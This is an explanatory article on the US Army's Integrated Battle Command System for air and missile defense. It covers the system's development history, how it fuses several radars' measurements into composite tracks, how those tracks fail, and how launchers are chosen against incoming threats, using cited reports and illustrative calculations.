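# The Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) and "any sensor, best shooter" fire control

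## What is IBCS, and why did the Army want it?

The Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) is the US Army's command and fire-control system for air and missile defense. It consists of the software, command posts and network equipment that soldiers use to watch the sky, decide what to shoot at and send firing commands to launchers. It connects radars and launchers that used to work only within their own unit, so that a launcher can fire at a target that another unit's radar is tracking. IBCS has no radars or missiles of its own. The American defense company Northrop Grumman builds it.

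IBCS is part of a larger acquisition program, Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD). Older documents call IBCS the Integrated Air and Missile Defense Battle Command System. It is easily confused with IBCS-Maneuver (IBCS-M), a separate Army program for counter-drone fire control. The Army chose another company, Anduril, for that work, according to DefenseScoop's *Army picks Anduril to provide next-gen fire control platform for IBCS-M program* (2025).

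### From detection to intercept

An air defense battery is a unit that uses a radar, a command post and launchers to protect a particular site or force, such as an airfield, a port or a troop concentration. The radar sends out radio pulses and picks up the echoes. A single echo shows only that something was at a certain point at a certain moment, but a computer can link several echoes into a track, which is a running estimate of the object's position, motion and identity. The battery needs a track because its interceptor missiles must fly to where the target will be, which may be many kilometers from where the radar last detected it.

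Next, the crew has to identify the object. Its speed, height and flight path help distinguish a ballistic missile from a cruise missile, an airliner or a drone. Telling friend from enemy requires other evidence, such as the reply to a coded radio query, a filed flight plan or the rules for that piece of airspace. A mistake can let a missile through or kill a friendly aircrew.

If the object is hostile, the crew still needs to know whether it threatens what the battery defends, whether an interceptor can reach it in time, and whether someone with the authority to order a shot has done so. After launch, the battery keeps tracking the target and sends corrections to the interceptor, which in most modern designs finds the target with its own seeker in the last seconds. The crew then checks whether the target is gone and, if it isn't, fires again if time allows.

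### The traditional Patriot battery

Patriot is the Army's main weapon against aircraft, cruise missiles and shorter-range ballistic missiles. A traditional battery has one radar, one engagement control station (a truck-mounted shelter for a small crew) and up to eight launchers. The radar is a flat panel that steers its beam electronically and does not rotate as it scans. It covers roughly a third of the horizon, and the crew must turn the whole radar to look elsewhere. The launchers have no sensors of their own and fire on command from the control station, using data from that one radar, which also supports the interceptor in flight.

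Other Army air defense units followed the same pattern. According to Laird's *IBCS at the Crossroads* (2026), Patriot, the higher-altitude missile defense system THAAD and the short-range units each had their own radar picture, fire-control logic and command post. A battalion headquarters could coordinate Patriot batteries by passing tracks between them and assigning them targets, but each battery still needed its own radar to shoot.

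This made the radar the battery's weak point. If it breaks down or an enemy hits it, none of the battery's launchers can fire, even if they still have missiles. A radar also reveals its position when it transmits, which helps an attacker find the one vehicle whose loss would disable eight launchers.

Even a healthy radar leaves gaps. Cruise missiles and drones can fly around the wedge and arrive from behind, or use hills as cover. On perfectly flat ground the curve of the Earth still hides low targets. A standard approximation for the distance at which a radar can see an object is

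d ≈ 4.12 (√h₁ + √h₂),

where d is in kilometers and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the object in meters. Take a radar antenna 5 meters up and a cruise missile flying at 50 meters. The radar can first see the missile at about 38 kilometers. At 250 meters per second, roughly airliner speed, the missile covers that distance in about two and a half minutes, and every step described above has to fit inside that time. Now put a second radar 30 kilometers closer to the attacker, along the missile's path. It sees the missile two minutes earlier, but in the traditional arrangement the first battery cannot fire on what the second radar sees. (The numbers are illustrative and do not describe any tested performance.) For ballistic missiles, which come down from high altitude, the horizon matters much less and the facing of the radar matters more.

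The third problem is wasted interceptors. Two batteries with overlapping sectors may both fire at the same incoming missile. Suppose each interceptor independently has an 80% chance of destroying its target. Two interceptors then give a 96% chance. If a neighboring battery also fires two, the chance rises to 99.8%, so the second pair adds less than four percentage points and can't be used against the next target. With a shared picture, one battery could hold its fire.

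Laird argues that this cost has become pressing because the United States and its partners used interceptors in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran, faster than industry could comfortably replace them. Laird also blames a failure to combine national radar pictures for an incident in that campaign in which Kuwaiti forces fired on American F-15s. That may be right, but the article argues for buying more IBCS and cites no investigation of the incident.

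### "Any sensor, best shooter"

The Army's answer was to stop tying each launcher to one radar. Under the principle of "any sensor, best shooter", any connected radar may support a shot from the best-suited connected launcher. The Army now also uses the phrase "any sensor, best weapon", as in *IBCS And The Future Of Offensive And Defensive Integrated Fires* by Williams (2026), technical director of the Army office that oversees IBCS. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, describes the benefits more cautiously in *Integrated Air and Missile Defense Battle Command System (IBCS)*. It says the network lets a unit defend a larger area "in some cases" and reduces, but does not eliminate, the chance of double engagements.

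The formal aims are more exact than the slogan. The U.S. Army's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (IAMD) December 2021 Selected Acquisition Report* (2022), a status report to Congress, sets out what AIAMD must do for the defended force:

- give commanders a flexible choice of interceptors and firing rules, so that they can reach the level of effectiveness they have set, normally between 0.5 and 0.99;
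- defeat targets at times and places that a commander could not otherwise reach, by combining data from a unit's own radars and from others, out to the effective range of the missile;
- extend coverage to a full 360 degrees against aircraft, cruise missiles and other non-ballistic threats, and protect high-priority sites better;
- perform no worse than the systems already in the field.

The second aim is central to the idea. A traditional battery's missiles can often reach targets that its radar can't see, so the radar limits the engagement zone. AIAMD is supposed to make the missile's reach the limit instead. The last aim is important because a network adds processing and communication between the radar and the launcher, and a few seconds matter against a fast target. In the 2020 soldier test, IBCS performed worse than the older systems against some threats, mainly because it reacted more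 slowly.

Physically, the system has few kinds of parts. Soldiers work from an engagement operations center, a mobile shelter with computers and communications; Airforce Technology, a trade publication, gives its crew as eight to ten people. The centers, radars and launchers exchange data over the Integrated Fire Control Network. Mobile relays extend that network to distant equipment, and interface kits adapt older radars and launchers so that they can connect to it. "Any sensor" therefore means any sensor for which engineers have already built and tested a connection. The main connected equipment is:

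- Patriot: the existing radars and launchers, which the kits connect separately so that a launcher no longer depends on its own battery's radar.
- Sentinel: a smaller rotating radar that watches for aircraft, cruise missiles and drones in all directions.
- LTAMDS (Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor): a new three-faced radar, meant to replace the Patriot radar and to cover all directions at once.
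- IFPC (Indirect Fire Protection Capability): a new launcher for defending fixed sites, with the AIM-9X heat-seeking missile as its first interceptor.

The IFPC platoon is an example of a unit designed around IBCS from the beginning. It has four launchers, one Sentinel radar, one engagement operations center and at least one relay, according to *Indirect Fire Protection Capability Increment 2 (IFPC Inc 2)*, a report by the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon office that reports on weapons tests independently of the services. The platoon can fight alone or join a larger task force in which Patriot equipment shares the same network.

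The two newest items, LTAMDS and IFPC, were still some way from general service in the test office's latest reports. In a 2024 trial LTAMDS had low reliability and took unacceptably long to set up and pack away, and DOT&E's *Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS)* rates it as not currently suitable. The Army planned to send two specially configured sets to Guam in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, and to decide on full-rate production in the summer of 2028. The same decision on IFPC was due in early 2027, although prototypes had already gone to South Korea. A new version of Sentinel, the A4, is also in testing, and DOT&E's *Sentinel A4 Radar* raises doubts about the second phase of its initial operational test, which leaves out some critical capabilities.

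LTAMDS would cover the area behind a Patriot battery even without a network, since it has no blind side. It would not help a battery whose only radar has been destroyed, or one with a ridge blocking its view. Those batteries need a second radar somewhere else and a way to fire using that radar's data.

The Army also wanted fewer kinds of command post. CSIS counts seven older command and control systems that IBCS is to replace. An Army article, *PC the 'ideal environment' to experiment with, grow AMD capabilities* (Whetston, 2024), names among them the command nodes of Patriot, THAAD, and air defense headquarters at brigade level and above. This remains partly an ambition. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists the four items above as equipment that IBCS integrates, but not THAAD.

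### From the mid-2000s to 2026

Sources disagree about when IBCS began, mostly because they date it from different events. The Army's acquisition report uses December 2009, when the Pentagon approved full development and the Army chose Northrop Grumman as prime contractor. Dahlgren (2021), in *US Army Completes IBCS Development*, also uses 2009. Williams places the concept in the early 2010s, which is hard to reconcile with a contractor already at work in 2009. Funding began before the formal program. The acquisition report lists 16 years of appropriations by the time of its writing, which puts the first funds in about 2006 or 2007, and Northrop Grumman's development contract has a fiscal 2008 number. The work probably started in the mid-2000s and became a formal program at the end of 2009.

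In 2012 the Pentagon restructured that program, raised the planned number of engagement operations centers from 285 to 431 and extended the architecture to more kinds of unit. Initial production was originally planned for 2015, but the program stalled just short of production in 2016, when a test with soldiers exposed unstable software. CSIS reported that August that the production decision was still pending. In December 2017 the Pentagon approved a new plan that moved initial production to 2020 and 2021, and it authorized that production in January 2021, after a delay that Dahlgren puts at four years. Northrop Grumman won a five-year contract in December 2021 for up to 160 systems for the Army and foreign buyers. The Defense Acquisition Board, which rules on the Pentagon's largest programs, approved full-rate production in April 2023. Defense Daily's *Army's IBCS Approved For Full-Rate Production*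 links the approval to the completion of initial operational testing the previous fall.

The Pentagon's inspector general also had doubts about the program and recommended postponing the initial production decision. According to Defense Daily's *DoD Should Postpone IAMD Initial Production Decision Until Testing Completes*, the auditors objected that the Army might spend more than $400 million on a program it had not shown it could control. By the end of 2021, the Army estimated that the whole acquisition would cost about $8.9 billion in 2020 prices, for 485 engagement operations centers, including development units.

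American units received the system slowly after full-rate production was approved. The first units from initial production arrived only in June 2024. The Army planned to equip three battalions in quick succession and complete deliveries to the third by July 2025. But it can convert a Patriot battalion only when that battalion is home from deployment, which happens rarely, according to an official quoted by Defense Daily. In an October 2025 release, published by EDR Magazine as *Integrated battle command system proves performance in flight test* (2025), Northrop Grumman said the new hardware was on its way to Europe and the Indo-Pacific. A further operational test began in June 2025 and was due to end in early 2026. The Army wanted the results before deciding on a general release to Patriot battalions and on fielding in those two regions.

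Shephard's *Northrop Grumman pushing ahead with smaller Integrated Battle Command System*, the most recent account, reported in September 2026 that Poland, the first foreign buyer, had IBCS in service while the US Army was still introducing it. In May, Laird put planned production at just under two battalion sets a year. At that rate, the traditional Patriot battery will remain in service for some time.

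In October 2025 the Army asked industry for a "smaller and more agile" IBCS design (Schere, 2025, *Army wants smaller, more agile design for IBCS architecture*), and Northrop Grumman has worked on a compact version, the IBCS Adaptive Framework. Williams emphasizes that the network reroutes data by itself when it loses a component. But Laird, who supports the system, calls a single large operations center a single point of failure, because its tents and parked vehicles are easy to spot from above and losing it would blind the local defense. The Army set out to remove a similar weakness from the Patriot battery, where the point of failure was the radar rather than the command post.

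## How does IBCS turn many radars' readings into one track?

A launcher can fire on another unit's radar data only if the data locates the target accurately and arrives in time. IBCS tries to meet both conditions by merging the readings of all the connected radars that can detect an object into one composite track. The Army has been fairly open about the equipment that carries the readings, but it has not published the algorithm that merges them. However, the textbook method is public, as is the general design of an older Navy system that does much the same job. Together they give a fair idea of what the IBCS software has to do and where it can go wrong.

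### From the radar to the operations center

In a 2015 Army test, a drone standing in for a cruise missile flew toward a defended site too low for the Patriot radar to detect, but two Sentinel radars were on the same network. According to Shephard Media's *IAMD Battle Command System in new test*, IBCS used the Sentinels' composite data to calculate how Patriot's PAC-3 interceptors could engage the drone.

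A radar's own processor first turns each radio echo into a measurement of distance, compass direction and elevation angle at a particular moment. A hardware interface kit then converts the measurement into a form that the rest of the network can use. This conversion is needed because Sentinel, Patriot and THAAD use incompatible data formats, as Breaking Defense's *Army IBCS* explained in about 2020. Existing radars also put out finished tracks and were not designed to hand over the underlying measurements.

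On Patriot, part of the kit goes into the engagement control station, which changes from a command post into an adapter for the radar. Shephard Media's *US Army seeks follow-up to IAMD Raytheon A-Kit* calls this new variant of the station the Radar Interface Unit.

Some of the connecting software comes from the Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI), which has worked on IBCS since before it was a formal program. Manufacturers build GTRI's code library into their radars and launchers to automate much of the communication with IBCS (GTRI, 2025). GTRI also wrote scripts that imitate IBCS, so manufacturers can test the connection in their own laboratories.

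The kit sends the measurement either straight to an engagement operations center or to a relay that passes it on, according to DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)*. Shephard Media describes an early demonstration that used two vehicle-mounted and three dismounted relays to reach remote radars and weapons. The network for a live-fire test in August 2020 was larger. Seven relays connected two Patriot radars, two Sentinels, three Patriot launchers and four operations centers across an area of 50 kilometers, according to Roque's *US Army's IBCS network cruising through limited user test*.

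The computers in the operations center merge the incoming measurements and update the composite track. Soldiers see the track on their screens as part of a shared air picture, and Williams writes that every level of command uses the same display software. The operations center can also send data back to an Army radar to direct where it looks, so one radar's detection can help another find the same object.

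### Finished tracks or raw measurements

Every radar already has its own tracking software, so the simplest way to share is to send finished tracks. Link 16, a widely used military data link, does this. The units establish which of them has the best track on an object, and only that unit transmits (Bath 2002, *Trade-Offs in Sensor Networking*). The method needs very little radio capacity, but it throws away everything the other radars measured. Brigadier General Brian Gibson told Breaking Defense that the Army had been stuck trusting one sensor's track on any given target and ignoring the others.

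A more advanced network can merge the radars' finished tracks, giving more weight to the accurate ones, or merge their measurements before each radar has smoothed them into a track. The Army office developing IBCS, under Major General Robert Rasch, wanted IBCS to merge measurements. IBCS can accept finished tracks and compare them, but Breaking Defense reports that it works best when it combines raw data into a single track. "Raw" here probably means individual position measurements, since the radio signal itself would be far too much data to send.

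The benefit is easiest to see with a target that turns. Suppose two radars each measure an aircraft's position every two seconds, at alternating moments. A radar working alone has to extrapolate for two seconds at a time. If the aircraft begins a 2 g turn just after a reading, so that it accelerates sideways at about 19.6 meters per second squared, it will be

½ × 19.6 × 2² ≈ 39 meters

from the predicted point when the next reading comes. With both radars' measurements in one stream, the wait is one second and the error is about 10 meters. Merging two finished tracks does not help nearly as much, because each of them has already fallen behind the turn. Bath gives the same factor of four for the reduction in lag when two identical sensors pool their measurements.

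Pooling readings also helps when each radar detects the target only some of the time. Two radars that each get too few readings for a steady track may have enough when their readings are combined. Once the network has a track, a radar can also accept faint echoes near the target's predicted position that it would normally discard as noise.

Measurements also take less data to send than tracks. In Bath's comparison, a measurement takes six numbers, three for position and three for accuracy. A track takes 33 if it includes a full description of its errors, which the receiver cannot reconstruct without the original readings. A network that sends tracks must therefore send them less often or simplify the error description.

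These advantages depend on the target. A ballistic missile part coasting above the atmosphere without thrusters cannot turn, and Bath finds that merging measurements and merging tracks are about equally accurate for such a target. The Army's preference for raw data therefore matters most against aircraft and cruise missiles, which can turn.

The Navy had already fielded a system based on this idea in 1998, the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), which shares unfiltered measurements among ships and aircraft. *Detection Systems Information Fusion* (Bath, Boswell and colleagues, 2005) explains that every participant runs the same software on the same measurements and so builds a nearly identical air picture. A ship can even engage a target using only data from other units. The article comes from the laboratory that conceived CEC and presents it as a success story, so its praise needs some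 discounting. It does show that the principle was workable before the Army's formal program began, but not that the Army's version works as well with different radars and with hills between the relays.

### How the calculation works

Whatever form the IBCS algorithm takes, the textbook method has to account for when each reading was taken, how the radars are aligned, which object each reading belongs to and how accurate each reading is.

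Radars take their readings at different moments, so each reading needs a time stamp. Suppose the latest estimate has an aircraft flying east at 250 meters per second, and a radar takes a new reading 0.4 seconds later. The software moves the estimated position 100 meters east before comparing it with the new reading.

The readings must also fit on one map. A radar measures distance and angles from itself, and converting these to a map position requires the radar's exact location and heading. Small errors in either shift everything the radar reports. Registration is the correction of these errors. One common method is to compare two radars' readings of the same aircraft and look for a constant offset. The U.S. Army's 2021 acquisition report lists "data registration and kinematic fusion" (merging data on position and motion) as components of IBCS track management. According to the report, when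 full development began in December 2009, the program rated failure to develop these components as a moderate risk because it could degrade performance or force the Army to buy another solution.

Next the software works out which readings belong to which object. Bath stresses that detections are usually anonymous, since one echo looks much like another, so the software matches them largely by position. It calculates a region around the predicted position that should contain the target with high confidence, say 99%, and a similar region around the new reading. If the regions overlap, the reading is a candidate for that track. For example, if the prediction and the reading each have a typical error of 20 meters, the typical gap between them is √(20² + 20²), or about 28 meters. A reading 30 meters from the prediction fits well. One 200 meters away almost certainly comes from something else,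 or from a badly aligned radar.

Finally, the software combines the matching readings and gives the accurate ones more weight. For two independent estimates x₁ and x₂ with typical errors σ₁ and σ₂, the standard formula is

x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

and the error σ of the result follows from

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂².

Each estimate's weight is the inverse of its variance (the square of its error), so an estimate with half the error counts four times as much.

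The formula is powerful because radars measure distance much better than direction. Suppose a target is 100 kilometers from each of two radars, with Radar A due west of it and Radar B due south, so their lines of sight cross at right angles. Each radar has an error of 20 meters in range and 300 meters across its line of sight. These figures are illustrative and do not describe any Army radar.

| | East–west error | North–south error |
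|---|---|---|
| Radar A, to the west | 20 m | 300 m |
| Radar B, to the south | 300 m | 20 m |
| Both, with weighting | about 20 m | about 20 m |

Suppose Radar A places the target 10 meters east of a reference point, and Radar B places it 236 meters east. A's error on this axis is 20 meters and B's is 300, so A's reading gets (300/20)² = 225 times the weight of B's. The combined estimate is 11 meters east, with an error just under 20 meters. A plain average would give 123 meters, with an error of about 150 meters, which is much worse than using Radar A alone. On the north–south axis, B's reading gets most of the weight.

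Most of the gain comes from viewing the target from different directions. If both radars looked from the same direction, combining their readings would reduce the 300-meter error only to about 212 meters. With lines of sight 30 degrees apart, the error in the worst direction would be about 53 meters. Bath says that such triangulation can shrink the region of uncertainty by a factor of 10 or more, but only if the network has an accurate description of each sensor's errors. Height remains a weak point in the example because both ground radars measure a low target's height through an angle, so neither can correct the other well. A sensor looking steeply down from an aircraft could correct the height estimate.

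The software repeats the weighting every time a reading arrives. In the usual textbook version, the Kalman filter, the two estimates are the predicted position and the new reading. Because the target may turn, the filter gives the prediction less weight the longer it goes without a reading.

### How false and duplicate tracks arise

The formula assumes that errors are random and tend to cancel. A constant error does not cancel. If Radar A's recorded heading is off by 1 milliradian, about 0.06 degrees, all its readings at 100 kilometers shift sideways by

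100,000 m × 0.001 = 100 meters.

At first, the 100-meter shift does little harm in the example. Radar A's sideways readings already scatter by 300 meters, and they have so little weight that the composite moves by less than half a meter. But if the target flies steadily and the software averages 100 independent readings, the scatter falls to about 30 meters while the shift stays at 100. Radar A now consistently puts the target in a different place from Radar B, and the software may treat the readings as two aircraft and create a second, false track. If Radar B stops transmitting, its readings can no longer correct the error.

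Timing errors have a similar effect. If the software treats 0.1-second-old data as current, a target moving at 1,000 meters per second, about three times the speed of sound, appears 100 meters behind its true position. That is five times the 20-meter range error in the example, so the software could fail to match readings from two radars whose clocks differ.

Engineers can loosen the matching rule to tolerate such offsets, but then it may attach one aircraft's readings to another's track. Bath describes how two tracks can swap their readings when aircraft fly close together. If operators have already marked one track as hostile and the other as friendly, the labels end up on the wrong aircraft. A stricter rule prevents swaps but splits single targets into duplicate tracks. Bath considers duplicates the less serious error, but they still make operators distrust the picture and can lead to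 two salvos at one target.

Firing a second interceptor because of a duplicate track would cancel one of the main benefits of sharing data through IBCS. Officials said that the added Sentinel radars in the August 2020 test gave operators extra minutes to plan and let them use one interceptor per target, half the usual number, according to Defense One's *Adding Sensors Saves Ammo, Army Network Testers Find* (2020). Two successful shots are too few to show that one interceptor is normally enough, but a better track gives a commander more reason to hold back the second.

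In Bath's calculations, combining measurements works better when radars lose the target from time to time. When they detect it reliably but have large uncorrected offsets, it is better to let each radar build its own track, which is at least consistent with itself, and match the tracks afterward.

DOT&E reported that IBCS showed multiple false tracks in the 2016 soldier test when only one target aircraft was flying, but it did not identify a particular cause. It also found significant problems with duplicate tracks between IBCS and Link 16. Duplicates can occur when another unit reports an aircraft over Link 16 while IBCS tracks the same aircraft with its own radars. Unless the software matches the two reports, the aircraft appears twice.

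### When a relay fails

Williams calls the fire control network a "self-healing mesh". In a mesh, a relay can link to several others, and the network reroutes data when a link breaks. Suppose a radar connects to Relay 1, which can reach the operations center through either Relay 2 or Relay 3. If Relay 2 fails, the data can go through Relay 3. In an August 2020 test, a jammer removed one of the seven relays. The Army believed the network had rerouted data around it, but had not yet verified this when Roque reported on the test.

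Rerouting cannot help if Relay 1 fails and the radar has no other link. DOT&E found in 2016 that relays had failed on multiple occasions, cutting off the attached radar or launcher so that operators could not use it. A disconnected radar may still work, but its measurements no longer reach the composite track and the operations center can't direct its search. IBCS also can't send a fire order to a disconnected launcher.

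IBCS may keep tracking a target after losing a radar if other radars can still detect it, though less accurately. Without Radar B in the earlier example, the north–south error would grow from 20 meters back toward the 300 meters of a single reading.

A damaged network can also degrade the track without cutting anything off completely. Messages may take longer to arrive by a detour, and the remaining relays have to carry more traffic. In Bath's model, the uncertainty of a track rises sharply once more than about 1% of messages go missing. According to the U.S. Army's acquisition report, as of September 2020 workstations in the same IBCS operations center could show different track pictures, as could different centers, especially during network disruptions. Lost messages would produce these differences if each center calculates its own picture from the messages it receives, as CEC participants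 do, but the report does not give the cause.

In November 2021, soldiers also used IBCS to command a successful intercept over a satellite link instead of the fire control network, according to the same report. A satellite link could keep distant units connected when no chain of relays can reach them, but it would probably add delay. If the satellite was in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometers up, the signal took about 0.24 seconds to travel up and back down. A target moving at 1,000 meters per second covers about 240 meters in that time.

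### Latency and other services' radars

Latency, the delay between a measurement and its use, causes less error if the time stamp is right. The software can then project the old reading forward to the present, and the remaining error depends on what the target did in between. A 2 g turn shifts a target by only 10 centimeters in 0.1 seconds, but the uncertainty grows quickly over longer gaps. In Bath's examples, a track that may wait up to 14 seconds for fresh data has three to five times the uncertainty of one that waits at most 2 seconds.

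The Army does not plan to connect every available sensor to the fire control network, partly because more users and more data tend to slow a network down. Rasch told Breaking Defense that the Army would decide on additional sensors case by case, so that none of them interfered with the timing needed for "hitting a missile with a missile." In August 2020, General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, described a much broader goal to reporters. According to Defense One, his ultimate vision was that it would not matter who owned a sensor or whether it was an air defense sensor. The two positions are compatible if the slower sensors only give warning. A report that is several seconds old is a poor basis for an intercept, but operators can still use it to aim a faster radar.

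IBCS's control over a radar also depends on which service owns it. Rasch expected IBCS operators to control the Army's radars directly, but thought the other services would probably share their data and keep control of their radars, which they had bought for their own missions. Rasch and Gibson thought this was probably wise. Under this arrangement, "any sensor" can include a Marine Corps radar, but IBCS can only use what that radar happens to detect and cannot order it to concentrate on a threat to an Army unit.

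The Army's acquisition report states that, as of September 2020, IBCS could not use tracks from "non-organic" sensors, meaning those outside the unit, for engagements. A flight test in July 2021 included sensors from other services. The U.S. Army's *Army announces Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) Flight Test* lists a Marine Corps G/ATOR ground radar on the network alongside two Sentinels and a Patriot radar, and CSIS's *In IBCS Test, Patriot, F-35s Intercept Cruise Missile Target* adds two Air Force F-35 fighters. Unlike the Army radars, the Marine radar sent its track data through a bridge between IBCS and the Navy's CEC, according to the Australian defense publication ADBR, which also reports that the F-35s contributed to the composite track used for the engagement. Because three Army radars were on the same network, the test does not establish that the other services' data alone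 would have been good enough to fire on.

Army-owned systems can also be hard to connect. THAAD has some of the Army's most powerful radars, with a range of up to 1,000 kilometers, but when Rasch and Gibson spoke, the five-year budget had no money to connect it to IBCS. GTRI later took part in a study of how to do it. The most promising option would disconnect THAAD's radars and launchers from its own command system and connect them to IBCS as separate items.

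## How does IBCS choose a launcher and guide its interceptor?

Once IBCS has a composite track, the software has to work out where the object is going, how dangerous it is, which launchers can reach it in time and which of them should fire. It then shows the operators an engagement solution, which proposes a launcher, interceptor and firing time. The Army has not published the rules IBCS uses to make these choices, but every air defense system faces the same problem, and Army officials have described parts of IBCS's method.

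### Which launchers can reach the target?

Gravity and air resistance determine the path of a ballistic missile that cannot steer, so software can project its track forward to a likely point of impact. The projection depends heavily on the quality of the track, since an error of 5 meters per second in the estimated speed puts the predicted position off by 500 meters after 100 seconds. A cruise missile can turn at any moment, so the software has to revise its prediction with every new reading. Some ballistic missiles can now maneuver too. In CSIS's *Strategic Landpower Dialogue* (2026), Lieutenant General Frank Lozano, who heads the Army office that buys missiles and air defenses, called them one of the hardest problems, partly because defenders can't be sure what the missiles are aimed at.

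The next step is to rank the threats. Commanders list the sites they most want to protect. A missile heading for an airfield on that list comes before one heading for open country, which may not need an interceptor. Urgency also affects the ranking, so operators can wait to engage a slow drone 20 minutes away while they deal with a missile that will land in two minutes.

The software can then rule out launchers that have no suitable interceptor left or have lost their link to the network. An IFPC launcher may stay short of missiles for a while because, according to DOT&E, crews can't reload single interceptors in the field and have to exchange a whole magazine. The software can also rule out launchers that are too far from the target's path or face the wrong way. TWZ's *New Patriot Interceptors To Allow For “Over-The-Shoulder” Shots At Passing Targets* reports that the Army has looked into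 new Patriot interceptors and launchers for shots at targets that have already flown past, which suggests that the present equipment is poor at such shots.

Other launchers are ruled out because their interceptors cannot reach the target in time. Suppose, using illustrative speeds, that a cruise missile is 40 kilometers from an airfield and flies straight at it at 250 meters per second. A launcher at the airfield fires interceptors that average 700 meters per second, and the commander wants to destroy the missile at least 5 kilometers out. If the crew fires after 60 seconds, the missile is 25 kilometers away. The missile and interceptor close at 950 meters per second and meet about 26 seconds later, 18 kilometers from the airfield. If the interceptor misses and the crew takes 10 seconds to confirm this and fire again, the second interceptor meets the missile nearly 12 kilometers out.

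Suppose the crew fires after 110 seconds. The first interceptor still meets the missile 9 kilometers out. A second one, fired after a miss, would meet it at 4.9 kilometers, just too late. To have two chances, the crew must fire both interceptors at once.

Air defenders call the slower method shoot-assess-shoot, and units often use it when they have enough room, according to the trade publication Army Recognition. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of destroying the target, both methods succeed 96% of the time. But shoot-assess-shoot uses an average of 1.2 interceptors, because the crew fires the second only after a miss, while the faster method always uses two. An early track from a distant radar can therefore save interceptors by giving the crew time to assess the first shot. It can also let the crew use a launcher farther back, if that launcher has a better angle on the target and the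 extra warning gives its interceptor time to get there.

### What does "best" mean?

Several launchers may still be on the list, and the one that is best by one criterion may be worst by another. The criteria could include the chance of a kill, the time to spare, the cost of the interceptor, and how likely the commander is to need that missile later.

Official sources confirm that the choice of weapon depends on both the chance of a kill and the remaining stock of interceptors. Williams writes that IBCS determines the most effective weapon for each threat while "conserving advanced interceptors for high-end targets." Williams also includes "non-kinetic" weapons, a category that covers jammers and lasers, but does not explain how the software weighs a better chance of a kill now against saving interceptors for later.

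Commanders probably make part of this choice in advance. Under the Army's formal aims, they can set the level of effectiveness they want and choose interceptors and firing rules to reach it. If each interceptor has a 0.8 chance of destroying its target, one per target is enough for a commander who wants at least a 0.75 chance, but reaching 0.95 takes two.

Time matters in IBCS at least as a limit, since an interceptor that arrives too late is useless. But neither Williams nor Rasch, in the interview with Breaking Defense, mentions spare time as a reason to choose one launcher over another when both can intercept the target.

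They don't mention price either. Lozano wants cheaper types to make up about 60% of the Army's missiles and munitions, but that is a purchasing goal, not a rule for choosing a launcher. TWZ's *New Surface-To-Air Missile Enters Army Mid-Tier Air Defense Competition* reports that the Army is also looking for a second IFPC interceptor, which should be much cheaper than Patriot's. Using such a missile against a drone would save money and keep a Patriot interceptor for a harder target, but IBCS could recommend it without any price data, simply because Patriot interceptors are scarce.

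In a July 2026 release on WebWire, *Tested and Trusted*, Northrop Grumman similarly credits accurate IBCS data with preserving "magazine depth", the number of interceptors still available. The release includes no figures.

### Two launchers, two missiles

The best launcher for one target can be the wrong choice for the whole defense. For example, a ballistic missile and a cruise missile might approach at the same time. Launcher A has one interceptor, with a 0.8 chance of destroying either missile. Launcher B also has one, with a 0.7 chance against the cruise missile and no chance against the ballistic missile.

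If the software evaluates only the cruise missile, it will pick A because 0.8 is more than 0.7, which leaves nothing to stop the ballistic missile. The table compares the options by expected kills, the average number of missiles destroyed if the same attack happened many times.

| Choice | Expected kills |
|---|---|
| A fires at the cruise missile, B holds | 0.8 |
| A and B both fire at the cruise missile | 1 − (0.2 × 0.3) = 0.94 |
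| A fires at the ballistic missile, B at the cruise missile | 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5 |

The third option is the best, even though it sends the weaker interceptor at the cruise missile.

So far the two missiles have counted equally. Suppose instead that stopping the ballistic missile is worth *w* times as much as stopping the cruise missile. The third option is then worth 0.8*w* + 0.7, and firing both interceptors at the cruise missile is worth 0.94, so the third option is better whenever *w* is above 0.3. If the ballistic missile will land in an empty field, *w* is close to zero and both interceptors should go to the cruise missile. The software therefore needs a predicted impact point before it can compare launchers sensibly.

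The same calculation gives the value of saving an interceptor for later. Suppose only the cruise missile has appeared, and there is a chance *q* that a ballistic missile will follow before anyone can reload. Firing A now gives 0.8 expected kills. Firing B gives 0.7 and keeps A's interceptor available, for a total of 0.7 + 0.8*q* expected kills. B is the better choice if *q* is more than 0.125. Neither the software nor the commander can measure *q* during an attack, so someone has to estimate it from intelligence or write a firing rule that assumes a value for it.

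Researchers call the general version the weapon–target assignment problem. The aim is to choose the assignment that makes

Σⱼ vⱼ [1 − Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)]

as large as possible, where vⱼ is the value of stopping target j, and pᵢⱼ is the chance that interceptor i destroys it. The product covers only the interceptors assigned to that target. With 20 interceptors and 20 targets there are about 10²⁶ possible assignments, far too many to check one by one, so practical software has to look for a good answer by shortcuts.

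The method IBCS uses is not public, nor is whether it considers a whole raid together. Read literally, Williams's phrase about the most effective weapon for "each threat" describes the one-target-at-a-time rule that gives 0.8 in the example, but the part about conserving advanced interceptors suggests a broader method. In about 2020, Breaking Defense described the algorithms as sophisticated but not artificial intelligence. In September 2026, Shephard reported that Northrop Grumman wants to improve the AI features of IBCS, though that may or may not include launcher selection.

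### How to keep two batteries off the same target

Double firing does the most harm when there is a second missile to stop. Suppose two batteries have two interceptors each, and each interceptor has a 0.8 chance of destroying its target. If all four are fired at one missile, the expected number of kills is 0.998, and the other missile gets through. If each battery fires both of its interceptors at a different missile, the expected number is 1.92. If the batteries choose independently and at random, they will pick the same missile half the time, for an average of about 1.46 kills.

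With a shared track, the software can mark the target as engaged on every connected display once the first battery has fired its pair. The target then has a 4% chance of surviving, so another interceptor would add at most 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032 expected kills, compared with 0.8 if fired at the second missile. The software should therefore recommend the second missile to the second battery. The first battery can still fire again if its pair misses and there is time.

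This works only if both batteries have the same air picture. Double shots can still happen if one target appears as duplicate tracks, or if two operations centers approve shots before either receives the other's message.

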